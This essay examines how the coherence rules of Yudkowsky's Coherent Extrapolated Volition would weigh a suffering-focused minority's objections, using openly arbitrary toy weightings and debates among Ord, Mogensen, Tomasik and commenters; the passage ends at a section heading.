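# Suffering-Focused Minorities and the Coherence Requirement of Coherent Extrapolated Volition

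## What CEV asks for, and who puts suffering first

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what an extremely powerful artificial intelligence should do if its builders could make it do whatever they chose. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should work out what human beings would want if they knew more, had thought longer and had matured together, and should then act on those wishes where they agree. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want under those conditions. Coherence means strong, clear agreement among many extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement to counter it.

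The demand for agreement is a problem for anyone whose deepest moral concern most other people do not share. Suppose the AI extrapolates everybody alive and finds that nine tenths would mildly like to see forests and grasslands on other planets, or would not care either way. The remaining tenth strongly oppose the plan, because the forests would contain animals that go hungry, get parasites and are eaten. A simple head count favours planting. Yudkowsky rejected head counts, and allowed that a strong wish in a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak one in six tenths. He said only that it might, so it is uncertain whether the objectors would prevail, and some of them would like to stop much more than forests.

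### From Fred's boxes to humanity's wishes

Yudkowsky explains volition with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands over box A does what Fred said but leaves him without the diamond he wanted. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along. To extrapolate Fred's volition is to imagine a Fred who knows where the diamond is and ask him which box he wants.

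The step is tiny in the example with the boxes, but Yudkowsky then makes it enormous by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and that the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different educations would probably lead him to write different programs. But he already has some relevant wishes. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he has no idea what a paperclip is. It can be clear what someone would reject even when it is very unclear what they would choose, which is encouraging for people whose main moral aim is to prevent something.

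The definition of CEV sets four conditions on the imagined wisher. The diamond example illustrates the first, *knew more*. *Thought faster* covers both extra time and extra brainpower. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with a complicated arrangement of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. *Were more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that people themselves reject. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he reduced his hatred, as he hopes to do one day, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. *Had grown up farther together* requires the AI to model how people would change their minds by arguing with one another, rather than extrapolate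 each person in isolation.

People may still disagree after their volitions are extrapolated. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a volition and keep options open elsewhere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki page by Yudkowsky and others, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. The risk for a suffering-focused minority is that the AI would treat its concern like the toppings and not act on it. The AI would extrapolate only human beings now alive, so the animals in the planned forests would affect the result only as far as some person's extrapolated volition takes their side.

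How much an extrapolated wish should count depends partly on how reliable the extrapolation is. Yudkowsky offers three measures, which he calls ad hoc:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Perhaps the most anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Given the banana you would not want it, and without it you would complain.
- **Distance** is the difficulty of explaining the wish to your present self. At short distance you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation; at medium distance you would need long education and argument first; at long distance the wish would be blankly incomprehensible to you.

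All three can affect a moral conviction as easily as an appetite. Someone might, after reflection, condemn any future that contained torture and also grieve over an empty universe. Their volition is muddled if every populated future on offer contains some torture. Someone else might put suffering first only if they read the right book at the right age, which is an example of spread. Muddled opposition weighs less on Yudkowsky's account, so the tenth who object to the forests need to be clear as well as passionate.

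Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, meaning a starting procedure that may rewrite or replace itself if extrapolated humanity prefers something else. The replacement might not extrapolate anyone's wishes. A protection for minorities in the first version therefore lasts only as long as the extrapolated population wants to keep it.

Yudkowsky does not now recommend CEV to anyone building a first advanced AI. Arbital gives several reasons: the mission is open-ended, the goal refers back to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" involves many value judgements that someone would have to teach the machine. It recommends starting with a "Task AGI", a general AI that its makers use for limited jobs, and keeping CEV for later. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky went further and doubted that humans of ordinary intelligence should try to implement CEV at all. Recent writers on AI alignment are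 similarly cautious. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV cannot guide anything until the whole extrapolation problem is solved. The puzzle about the forests remains even if nobody builds CEV, because any scheme for pooling people's considered wishes has to decide how to treat a fierce objection from a few.

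### The people who put suffering first

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering, above all severe suffering, priority over creating happiness or other goods. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks the reader to imagine walking past a house where a person is enduring torment that the reader could relieve at no personal risk. It is hard to think of anything more important to do. Many people who would not call themselves suffering-focused agree, but they disagree about what follows, so Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, treat the label as a matter of degree.

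Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* gives a useful classification of four versions of the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome and that suffering dominates in deciding which outcome is best. Knutsson (2016) complained that the essay makes strong claims without citing published work that challenges them, so it is safer to rely on for its definitions than for its account of the debate.

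On the *absolute* view, only suffering counts. The main reason for holding it is the idea, old in Buddhist and Epicurean thought, that happiness at its best is the absence of anything wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes a thousand monks meditating in perfect contentment, ten minutes before their temple collapses and kills them all. You can't save them, but you can release a gas that would give them ecstasy until they die. Releasing it seems pleasant enough but not at all urgent. By contrast, nobody could regard turning a thousand people's mild pain into agony as a small matter. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *minimalist axiologies* (2024) develops the same idea into a family of theories without intrinsic positive value. Ord replies with the example of a utopia that is about to lose almost all its joy, though nobody in it will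 suffer. Someone who holds the absolute view would have no reason to prevent that loss.

On the *lexical* view, happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, just as a word beginning with B comes after every word beginning with A in a dictionary, whatever its later letters are. The argument for this view is that severe suffering has a victim, who is wronged when others could help and don't, whereas a happy person who never comes to exist is not there to be wronged. Knutsson and Vinding give this argument for severe suffering only. It is harder to defend for all suffering, since Ord can object that a lexical theorist would have to wreck a paradise to spare one inhabitant the prick of a rose thorn.

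This leads to the *threshold* view, on which some suffering is so bad that no happiness can outweigh it, though pinpricks and toothaches can be outweighed. Its defenders most often appeal to what people say they would choose for themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk asks whether you would rather die painlessly now or undergo a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Some people would choose to die. Others would accept the torture to get the bliss, but accepting it for oneself is different from accepting it on behalf of a stranger who gets only the torture.

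There is also a more formal argument. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, states the threshold view as a claim about populations. It holds that there is a single level of lifetime misery, fixed in advance, that no good lives can make up for. Take any population X you like, and any group Y of additional people with good lives, however many and however good. Then

X is better than X + Y + one person at that level.

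Mogensen derives this from two premises that many people find plausible separately:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. Whatever good lives we add to the world, the addition makes things worse if enough bad lives come with it, even mildly bad ones.

The derivation also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people a choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking. Given those assumptions, premise 1 implies that one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. If one tortured life were at least as good as some number k of mildly bad ones, then by repeated addition m tortured lives would be at least as good as m × k mildly bad ones for every m, which contradicts premise 1. By premise 2, some number of mildly bad lives is enough to spoil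 the addition of Y. One tortured life is worse than that many mildly bad lives, so it spoils the addition too.

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and uses the argument to find out what rejecting it would commit us to. Ord would presumably reject premise 1, because it assumes the kind of jump he objects to in threshold views. He argues that agony shades into a pinprick through steps that a sufferer could barely notice, so a threshold theorist must believe that one of those steps makes an infinite difference.

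The *weighted* view has no jumps. Happiness can always outweigh suffering, but it takes much more happiness than suffering to do so. Another case from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests why people hold this view. You can fly to a planet where 1,000 beings live in misery and make their lives happy, or fly to an empty planet and create 1,000,000 happy beings. Many people would go to the miserable planet, which seems to imply a rate of at least a thousand to one, although some of them may be indifferent to creating people rather than especially concerned about suffering. Ord objects that any such rate overrides the trade-offs people would choose for themselves. Suppose everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, measured by what each contributes to a person's wellbeing. Giving suffering ten times the weight would count that trade-off as a net loss of 40.

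Finally, *pluralists* put suffering first but also care about other things, such as autonomy, honesty and a right not to be killed. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that most suffering-focused views are pluralist. One reason it gives for suffering-focused views is that other values have diminishing returns. A world with plenty of love and adventure gains little from a bit more, while the thousandth victim of torture suffers no less than the first. Pluralists matter for CEV because their other commitments overlap with everyone else's. Knutsson and Vinding point out that a view that includes rights can forbid destroying the world, even though critics most often accuse suffering-focused views of recommending it.

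### Narrow and broad objections

So the "suffering-focused minority" would not make a single demand, and the most important difference between its demands for CEV is how much of the future each rules out. A narrow objection excludes a small class of futures. Yudkowsky imagines a majority voting, against the wishes of a fifth of humanity, to let anybody with enough computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds in order to torture them. An objection to creating minds for torture is narrow. So is an objection to the eternal torture that, as Brian Tomasik worries in *CEV*, some people want for members of other religions. Almost any future worth having remains possible without either practice, and people who are not suffering-focused can object to them too.

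A broad objection rules out many outcomes. Tomasik also opposes those who would spread life throughout the universe regardless of the suffering it brings, and some who share his fears would want life not to spread at all. The threshold view can demand even more, because in a large enough population somebody will almost certainly fall below the threshold, and on this view it would then have been better if nobody in that population had existed. Mogensen notes that one can resist this conclusion by setting the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, or by holding that we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which population is best.

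The forests lie somewhere between, since a ban on them would still allow people to settle other planets without wild animals. An objection's breadth depends on the share of possible futures it rules out, regardless of how much suffering is at stake. The "lab universes" Tomasik fears, which someone might create as an experiment, would perhaps involve more suffering than anything else on his list, yet forbidding them would leave nearly everything else in our own future unchanged. Breadth matters because Yudkowsky asks for less agreement to rule out a small share of humanity's possible futures than a large one.

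The figure of a tenth is an assumption. The absolute view is unpopular now, and *Why do you reject negative utilitarianism*, which is sympathetic to it, calls it a minority view. But CEV counts people's views after extrapolation, and nobody has measured how many people would put suffering first then. A survey of present opinion would record what Yudkowsky calls ground zero, the decisions people actually make with the knowledge they have now. Tomasik expects some disagreements to survive any amount of thought, and gives the example of abortion, on which people still disagree after long reflection.

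## How the coherence rule weighs an objecting minority

If the people who put suffering first make up a tenth of extrapolated humanity, whether that is enough depends on about a page of rules in which Yudkowsky separates coherence from influence. Coherence is agreement among people, and influence is what the AI does in response, through acts and changes that serve the goals they share. The more an act would shape the future, the more coherence it needs. Yudkowsky gives no formula for these rules and partly withdrew them later in the same paper, but they contain most of what CEV offers a small group with a strong objection.

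### Sixty per cent against ten

Coherence rises as more people actively agree with a wish and falls as more people actively disagree. It also rises with the strength of people's support, which can come from strong emotion or from a settled philosophy, so a suffering-focused view reached through years of calm argument can still count as strong. People who don't care either way count for neither side.

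When Yudkowsky allowed that 10% of humanity might outweigh 60%, he assumed that the 10% had a clear wish as well as a strong one, and that the 60% were muddled as well as lukewarm. Some numbers help to show how much the muddle matters. The model below is only an illustration, and its figures are made up:

weight = share of humanity (in %) × strength × clarity

Strength is 1 for a mild wish and 3 for a determined one. Clarity runs from 0, for a wish that is hopelessly muddled or unpredictable, up to 1. If 60% of people have a mild and muddled wish for forests on other planets, they score 60 × 1 × 0.2 = 12. The determined 10% who oppose the forests score 10 × 3 × 0.9 = 27 and win. But if the 60% have clear wishes that are no stronger, they score 60 × 1 × 0.9 = 54, twice the objectors' score. The objectors win only if the majority's clarity is below 0.45.

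This ought to worry the objectors, because they are protected only while the majority is muddled, and extrapolation is likely to make people's wishes clearer. Yudkowsky argues that volitions might cohere because many disagreements rest on wrong guesses about facts or on poor reasoning, and knowing more and thinking faster would reduce both. The same improvements would presumably also resolve many of the conflicts among one person's own wishes. Somebody who loves the idea of a forest on Mars and hates the idea of a starving fawn is muddled now, but may well make up their mind after long reflection. The outcome then depends on how the muddled 60% decide. If they all favour the forests, the objectors lose by 54 to 27. If a third of them come down mildly against, the planters keep 40 × 1 × 0.9 = 36, while the objectors gain 18 and win by 45 to 36.

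A plain majority rule would still be far worse for minorities. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that had to obey the Condorcet criterion, a voting-theory standard that an option must win if a majority prefers it to each alternative. If 51% of people wanted the other 49% hurt, such an AI would hurt them as much as it could, even if the 51% barely cared. The criterion is tolerable for electing officials, who work under checks and balances, but nothing comparable would restrain the AI. Weighing the strength of preferences prevents this particular outcome. In the toy model, the 51% have a weight of about 5 if their wish has a strength of only 0.1, while the 49% who are desperate not to be hurt have a weight of 132.

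A reader of Tomasik's essay similarly argued that we need not worry about people who want members of other religions tortured forever, because they want it much less than the victims would want to avoid it. This is reassuring when the victims are people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, but if they are animals or minds that do not exist yet, the objecting tenth must supply all the strength of preference on the victims' side themselves or find allies.

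### Stopping the AI and stopping other people

Yudkowsky thinks that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and that the AI should be cautious about "yes" and attentive to "no". He imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to make people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we already have. Spread, muddle and distance should therefore weaken an instruction to act much faster than an instruction not to act.

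One simple way to put this into the model is to count opposition double. The determined tenth who oppose the forests then have a weight of 54, equal to the clear majority's. With a higher multiple, they would win. Yudkowsky does not say how much easier countering should be, so we cannot tell from the model who would win.

The rule favors whoever wants the AI to hold back, and that will not always be the suffering-focused tenth. Suppose the majority ask the AI to plant the forests and the tenth manage to block the request. The AI plants nothing, but the majority may own spaceships and seeds. To stop them from planting, the tenth need the AI to enforce a ban. Because the tenth are now asking the AI to act, the planters' resistance counts double. Against a muddled majority the ban scores 27 − 2 × 12 = 3, which is barely positive. Against a clear one it scores 27 − 2 × 54 = −81. The tenth can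 therefore keep the AI from planting the forests but still be unable to stop the majority from planting them.

Yudkowsky's leniency towards narrow objections partly makes up for this. The narrower the slice of possible futures that a ban removes, the less consensus it needs, and the more distant the future selves whose warning the AI may heed. Steering humanity into a narrow slice takes more consensus the narrower the slice is, because it gives up almost every other future. A ban on 99% of possible futures is the same as an order to live in the remaining 1%, so it needs just as much consensus, even if its supporters phrase it as an objection.

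### A narrow ban, a broad ban and a rescue

To compare different demands, let the balance be support minus twice the opposition. Suppose the balance must clear a threshold of 10 for a demand to rule out a narrow slice of futures, 60 to rule out a broad slice, and 100 to steer into a particular kind of future. These figures are as arbitrary as the earlier ones. In each row, only the suffering-focused tenth support the demand.

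| Demand | Support | Opposition, counted double | Balance | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may create minds in order to torture them | 10 × 3 × 0.9 = 27 | 2 × (5 × 2 × 0.5) = 10 | 17 | 10 | Passes |
| Life may not spread beyond the solar system | 10 × 3 × 0.9 = 27 | 2 × (30 × 1 × 0.9) = 54 | −27 | 60 | Fails |
| The AI must relieve the suffering of wild animals | 10 × 3 × 0.6 = 18 | 2 × (10 × 2 × 0.8) = 32 | −14 | 100 | Fails |

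The ban on creating minds for torture passes even without allies, and it would probably have many. Yudkowsky compares compassionate wishes to the light in a laser because they add up. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wish everyone well, whereas hostile groups want opposite things, so their hatreds cancel out. Likewise, people who want nobody tortured all want the same thing, while people who want heretics tortured disagree about who the heretics are. If half of humanity mildly and clearly supported the ban, its balance would rise from 17 to 62.

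Without those allies, support for a ban only narrowly clears the threshold. The table assumes that 5% of people want the freedom to create and torture minds, with moderate strength and considerable muddle. If 9% wanted it, the balance would fall to 9, just under the threshold. So a fairly small group can keep a cruel practice legal if hardly anyone outside the suffering-focused minority cares enough to forbid it.

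Yudkowsky's story about the fifth of humanity who cannot prevent such torture is harder on them than his own rules require. In it, the other four fifths prevail because they lose nothing under the rule, which sounds like a head count. But if their attachment to this freedom is mild and muddled, they weigh 80 × 1 × 0.2 = 16, or 32 when doubled, against 54 for a determined fifth, and the ban passes by 22. A majority with clear wishes would defeat it. A later version of the story on Arbital avoids this difficulty by supposing that 90% of people would benefit so much from being "God-Emperors" over artificial beings that they outweigh even a strong objection from the rest. A narrow objection is therefore most likely to succeed when few people strongly want what it forbids.

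The ban on spreading life beyond the solar system fails for two reasons, either of which would be enough. First, it has opponents, including anyone who would quite like their descendants to live near another star. Second, even if everyone else were indifferent, the determined tenth's 27 would fall far short of the 60 that a broad ban needs in this model.

Relieving wild-animal suffering is the most ambitious of the three. The supporters' clarity drops to 0.6 because people who agree that fawns should not starve may disagree about how to prevent it. They might favour contraception, feeding stations, redesigned predators or far fewer animals, and an AI would have to choose among these to act. Most of these plans would also look bizarre to the supporters' present selves, and that distance quickly weakens a positive demand.

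The plan also has committed opponents. One wish that Tomasik does not want included is the wish to preserve nature from human interference. A reader of his essay bet that many more people care about animals' feelings than about the beauty of brutality in nature, and that they care more strongly. Tomasik replied that hundreds of organisations worked to preserve the environment and basically none worked to reduce suffering in the wild. Neither remark shows what people would want after reflection. A member of a conservation charity may never have thought about how most young animals die. But some would know all about it and still want the forest left alone, and the cheesecake argument supports them. If our distant descendants might treasure wilderness for reasons we can't follow, we have a reason to stop anyone from dismantling it now.

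Arbital gives a more hopeful forecast for animals, in which even a small minority strongly opposed to hurting them should be decisive, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them. That seems right for factory farms, if people can have the same food without them, but it is less convincing for wild animals. Wilderness has always come with starvation, and the people who want wilderness may want it a great deal, even though they do not want the starvation itself.

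Supporters would not narrow their plan by recasting it as an objection and asking the AI only to prevent animals from starving. Yudkowsky does say that preventing things takes less influence than making specific things happen, but the new wording excludes just as many futures as the old one. It also exposes a gap in the rule, since he never explains how to measure a slice. If width means likelihood, it depends on a forecast. A ban on wild-animal suffering would look narrow if humanity were about to replace most wild nature anyway, because it would remove only a few unlikely futures. The same ban would remove most of the likely futures if people were expected to keep nature much as it is.

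### When wishes do not cohere

When a demand fails because too few people agree, the AI leaves the question open rather than adopting the opponents' position, as in Arbital's example of pizza toppings. If muddle and spread make the whole extrapolation too chaotic, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) says a young AI should not guess, but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way.

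*SIAI CV critique*, which uses the older name "collective volition", predicts a broader failure of coherence. Any forecast of what people would want covers many possible futures, each with its own probability, and perhaps no single collective volition holds across all of them. In that case, the theory would have no real effect on the future. Arbital replies that if nothing coheres, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to interpret people's wishes, since one could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing would cohere, but it doesn't help with the questions on which people remain divided, which may include many that trouble the suffering-focused.

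Leaving people to their own devices is a good rule for pizza toppings because the person who chooses the topping also eats it. But if humanity remains split over whether anyone may create a new universe in a laboratory, one of the possibilities that frighten Tomasik, the AI neither helps nor hinders. If one person in a billion wants to do it, that is about eight people today, and one of them with the right equipment is enough. A deadlock therefore favors people who want to act, because the AI does nothing for those who want to stop them.

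Leaving a matter open also doesn't keep things as they were. Nobody today can create a universe or fill a computer with billions of suffering minds. If a very powerful AI lets people do these things, their inability no longer protects against them, and the absence of a rule then determines much of what happens.

The essay *animal welfare concerns are dominated by post asi futures* considers a milder case, in which the builders succeed and the AI follows humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Some people still want parts of the Earth kept in a natural state, and others want to live out the lifespan of the universe in the countryside among real, unmodified animals. If the AI grants these wishes as ordinary preferences, like a choice of pizza toppings, some animals go on suffering. According to the essay, happy animals should vastly outnumber suffering ones if people also get the philosophy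 right. That could be enough for someone with a weighted view, on which enough happiness can outweigh suffering. The essay calls the outlook "kinda bleak" for negative utilitarians, because some suffering will almost certainly remain.

Much depends on how an AI would keep humanity's options open. It could stand aside, or it could prevent people from doing things that nobody could later undo. If it did the latter, opponents of spreading life through space would get at least a delay, because life that has spread to a thousand planets is very hard to remove. But an AI that protected only humanity's options would have no reason to prevent another hundred years of animals starving on Earth. Those years could not be undone for the animals, but humanity would still be free to choose whatever it liked afterwards.

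The default of standing aside suits people who want a universe full of happy people much better than it suits the suffering-focused. They need permission to settle other planets, and they have it unless somebody assembles a coherent objection. The suffering-focused need others to refrain, which only the AI or universal agreement could bring about. Those who want to fill the universe could also object that delay is not neutral for them, because people who might have lived never will. They would be right, which is why no default could satisfy everybody.

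### When a strong win rewrites the rules

Yudkowsky changed his mind about all this within two days of his first draft, and left the change in the paper. He decided that he had confused CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a pleasant world to live in, and that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the pleasant world. Extrapolated humanity might adopt those rules if it liked them, but the starting procedure could include them only if they did not make that procedure hard to replace with a better one.

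Yudkowsky would like ordinary rules to be written by compromise, but he would let a side that wins strongly enough rewrite the procedure itself without one. His reason is that a requirement to compromise is very hard to remove if removing it also takes a compromise. Programmers will make mistakes in the first version, and if every determined minority can hold up changes, it can also hold up the corrections. A few people who sincerely believe that death is good for us might then keep everyone else mortal for a very long time.

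Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky says it might suffice for writing the successor if an AI were 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. About a fifth of humanity would then be on the losing side. If the 80% are mild but clear and the 20% are determined, the toy model gives the majority 80 × 1 × 0.9 = 72 and the minority 20 × 3 × 0.9 = 54. Counting opposition double raises the minority's weight to 108, which is enough to block the change, but without the doubling they would lose. The doubling reflects the preference for "no", which is one of the rules that the revision makes optional.

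Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of humanity won a vote on the procedure, they might use it to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grow up to be just as selfish. He still refuses to forbid this in advance, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also asks his questioner whether they would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over them if they did not share it. This question is uncomfortable for the suffering-focused, because most people would see them as the small minority. Yudkowsky guesses that extrapolated humanity would write a bill of rights into the successor, ruling out the worst horrors and perhaps binding every later system too. The majority would still decide which rights to include.

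*Position*'s general objection is that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, a CEV-based AI would deceive people, and by the same reasoning it would permit any cruelty that idealised humanity approved of. *Position* would make accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules fixed requirements, whatever people wished, arguing that almost any set of goals needs them to succeed. Preventing suffering would not qualify by that test, because a civilisation can meet all four requirements and achieve most of what it wants while a great many animals in it are miserable.

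The revision leaves the minority some protection. The AI must still extrapolate everyone in the first round, including people whose views the majority dislikes, and it must not invent agreement where none exists. Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the outcome before the AI acted and could stop it but not alter it. This would give the judge, but not the minority, a kind of veto. A narrow objection still has a good chance of succeeding, because most people would probably include a ban on creating minds for torture in any successor they wrote. The broad objection and the plan to help wild animals no longer have any special standing.

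Suffering-focused minorities could still prevail if enough people came to agree with them, and the revised rules might help. Under the original rules, a determined fifth of people who loved wilderness could have held up a rescue of wild animals that the other four fifths wanted, but under the revised rules they might not be able to. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to run far enough to reveal which of our ordinary practices will one day horrify us as slavery does now, and he lists keeping chimpanzees in cages as one candidate.

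## Whether reflection would make the minority larger

Under CEV's original rules, a determined tenth of humanity might counter a mild and muddled majority, but the tenth was an assumption, and extrapolation might turn it into a half or a hundredth. People might come to care about victims they now overlook, such as wild animals or simulated minds. They might also give suffering more weight relative to happiness than they do today. Caring about more victims does not make anyone suffering-focused, because someone can care about every insect on Earth and still believe that enough contented insects make up for the wretched ones. When Tomasik's *CEV: a utilitarian critique* appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2013, one commenter thought that most people might well come to share his concern for animals, even insects, but doubted that they would ever give suffering as much priority over happiness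 as he does.

### Why concern might spread

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for expecting agreement compares kind wishes to the light in a laser. His examples of hostility are pairs of opposed groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast. If the two sides are about equally strong, their hostile wishes roughly cancel, and even weak goodwill among bystanders decides the outcome.

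He also expects extrapolation to strengthen goodwill, because it gives less weight to impulses that people would rather not have and models the social pressures that make people kinder as they grow up together. But he admits that the evidence is thin. He suspects that most people yearn to be better than they are, but calls his own reasoning on the point worthless. He worries that only a fifth of humanity might be kind and still account for all the famous cases of kindness, because everybody likes to pass such stories on.

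The laser argument works well against cruelty but is much weaker against the people most likely to outvote the suffering-focused, since hardly any of them hate anybody. People who want forests on other planets love forests, and love of forests adds up just as well as love of fawns. So does the wish for trillions of future people to enjoy their lives. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect agreement that life should stay in the solar system.

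Ignorance and convenience might explain more of the opposition than malice. A commenter on Tomasik's essay argued that most people have stronger instincts of concern for animals than their behaviour suggests. Meat is tasty, the animals are out of sight, and shoppers find it hard to picture a miserable life elsewhere. The population that buys the meat also passes laws against cruelty to animals. If people seem indifferent because of ignorance and convenience, then knowing more would remove part of the cause, and technology for producing meat without animals would remove most of the rest.

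The commenter offered the 2012 survey of LessWrong readers as evidence that thinking harder makes people care more about animals, but allowed that the readers' wealth might explain some of the result. Tomasik was encouraged that 12.4% of them were vegetarian, which was above average, but thought one would find about the same share at any elite university. The figure may therefore reflect who reads the forum rather than an effect of reflection.

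None of this shows that reflection would make people give more weight to suffering itself, but there is a separate argument for that. Tomasik thinks that people don't take the worst suffering seriously enough, and that many have never experienced anything as bad as torture or being eaten alive. Not knowing what it is like to burn seems as much a gap in knowledge as not knowing which box holds the diamond. Another commenter described experiencing intense suffering directly and seeing that it ought not to exist. If an AI extrapolated everyone until they really understood torture, many might adopt something like the threshold view.

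However, an AI that filled this gap fairly would also have to acquaint people with the best experiences a mind can have, which most have never felt either. Somebody who understood both extremes might become more willing to trade one for the other. It is also unclear whether full acquaintance with torture would correct a mistake or simply traumatise the imagined person, who would then agree to anything to make it stop.

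### People who know the facts and still disagree

The case against convergence starts with people who already know about the suffering and have not been persuaded by it. When Tomasik talks to ecologists and environmentalists about suffering in the wild, they almost always reply that there is a lot of it, but that it is acceptable because it is natural for the animals. He quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". Tomasik also has a very smart friend who wants to spread life as widely as possible, while accepting that this would create a great deal of suffering.

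A commenter called JGWeissman suggested that the ecologists are perhaps defending the food chain rather than the suffering in it. Without predators, herbivores would multiply and eat the vegetation, and on a large enough scale people would run out of breathable air. Someone who accepts wild-animal suffering because humans need ecosystems to survive could change their mind once humans no longer needed them. Tomasik agreed that the typical defender of nature had probably not considered future technology, and that some would change their minds if they did. He expected others, especially environmentalists, to keep their views.

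Tomasik also turns the point about technology around by supposing that 10 billion humans live on Earth for another billion years or two and nobody ever leaves. They share the planet with 10^18 insects, or a hundred million per person. If insects can suffer and their suffering counts, he thinks human happiness could never outweigh it. Yet people who have never thought about settling space still care a lot about humanity's survival. Tomasik concludes that they either care more about humans than about other animals or value things besides happiness and suffering, and he thinks both are true. Neither attitude is an error that more information would obviously correct.

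JGWeissman proposed teaching deep ecologists to reason better to see whether they still found natural suffering acceptable. This would be more informative than polling people who already pride themselves on their rationality, because, as Tomasik pointed out, that group attracts people with utilitarian leanings.

One defender of CEV argued that human beings are too alike to disagree fundamentally. On this view, we share a complicated psychology, and two people could have truly different values only if one of them had many improbable mutations. Apparent moral conflicts must then come from poor introspection and bad reasoning. But people with identical desires can still want incompatible things. If two neighbours each want above all to be richer than the other, no amount of wisdom will satisfy both. The argument is also weak against differences of degree. Giving suffering ten times the usual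 weight doesn't require a new mental organ, just as being unusually tall doesn't require a new body part.

A more promising reply is that some conflicts will last but might rarely matter. Tomasik expects people to go on disagreeing about abortion however long they reflect. One reader of the same essay suggested that an AI could arrange for nearly all pregnancies to be wanted, so that the question would rarely come up even though both sides kept their views. Something similar might work for the suffering of insects in simulated worlds. JGWeissman thought that a program could save computing power by replacing each insect's feelings with an abstract model of its behaviour. Tomasik feared that this might instead take more computing power or make the simulation less faithful, and that future people might not care enough to do it.

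### Many ways to extrapolate

Even if everyone's values could converge, the values they converged on might depend on the method of extrapolation. Tomasik describes human values as a thousand random shards of intuition, left over from evolution and upbringing. An algorithm that made some of them slightly more prominent could produce a drastically different result.

A commenter used to believe that simulated people didn't matter because they weren't real. Then they asked themselves whether a simulated copy of them would stop caring about itself on learning that it was a simulation. It obviously wouldn't, and they changed their mind. But if they had first spent years on LessWrong learning to distrust their feelings as biases, they might have decided that the copy was wrong to care. Reflection could lead the same person to care about billions of simulated minds or about none of them, without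 any mistake about the facts.

The order of arguments could matter just as much for people's views about suffering. Someone who first meets Mogensen's two premises may accept the threshold view and defend it for the rest of their reflection, while someone who first meets Ord's chain of barely noticeable steps from agony to a pinprick may reject thresholds for good. A perfect reasoner would presumably consider all the arguments together, but would still have to decide which premise to give up.

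A critic of the essay thought "arbitrary" was too strong. CEV leaves a lot unspecified but still rules out most possible value systems, and the critic knew of no other class of systems that was better overall. This is a fair defence of CEV as a bet for humanity, but a weaker one for a small group whose fate may depend on the details left open.

Yudkowsky would let the AI try more than one plausible definition of what humanity wants until it found one that gave a coherent answer. For example, it could vary how far it extrapolated or try two orders of evaluation. As safeguards, he requires the search to be small and to look only for coherence. But a search for coherence favours methods under which dissenters disappear. If extrapolating people by fifty years left a determined tenth who put reducing suffering first, and extrapolating them by five hundred years left none, the longer extrapolation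 would look more successful. It would look equally successful if it converted everyone else to the minority's view, although the difference would matter greatly to the minority.

If starting points matter this much, then persuading people before the procedure runs also matters. Tomasik thought CEV would almost certainly never happen, and he recommended spreading concern for wild animals directly instead of campaigning for it. One objection is that an AI running CEV would detect such attempts to rig the result and cancel them. Tomasik replied by asking where the cancelling would stop, and whether the AI would also correct for the large number of Catholics because their church discouraged birth control.

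In a note later added to the essay, Tomasik said that as of 2013–2014 he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise among value systems, because cooperating means giving up some of what you want so that you don't end up with nothing. He remained apprehensive about what CEV might conclude, and he did not predict in the note that reflection would lead other people to share his views.

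### Moral truth and free parameters

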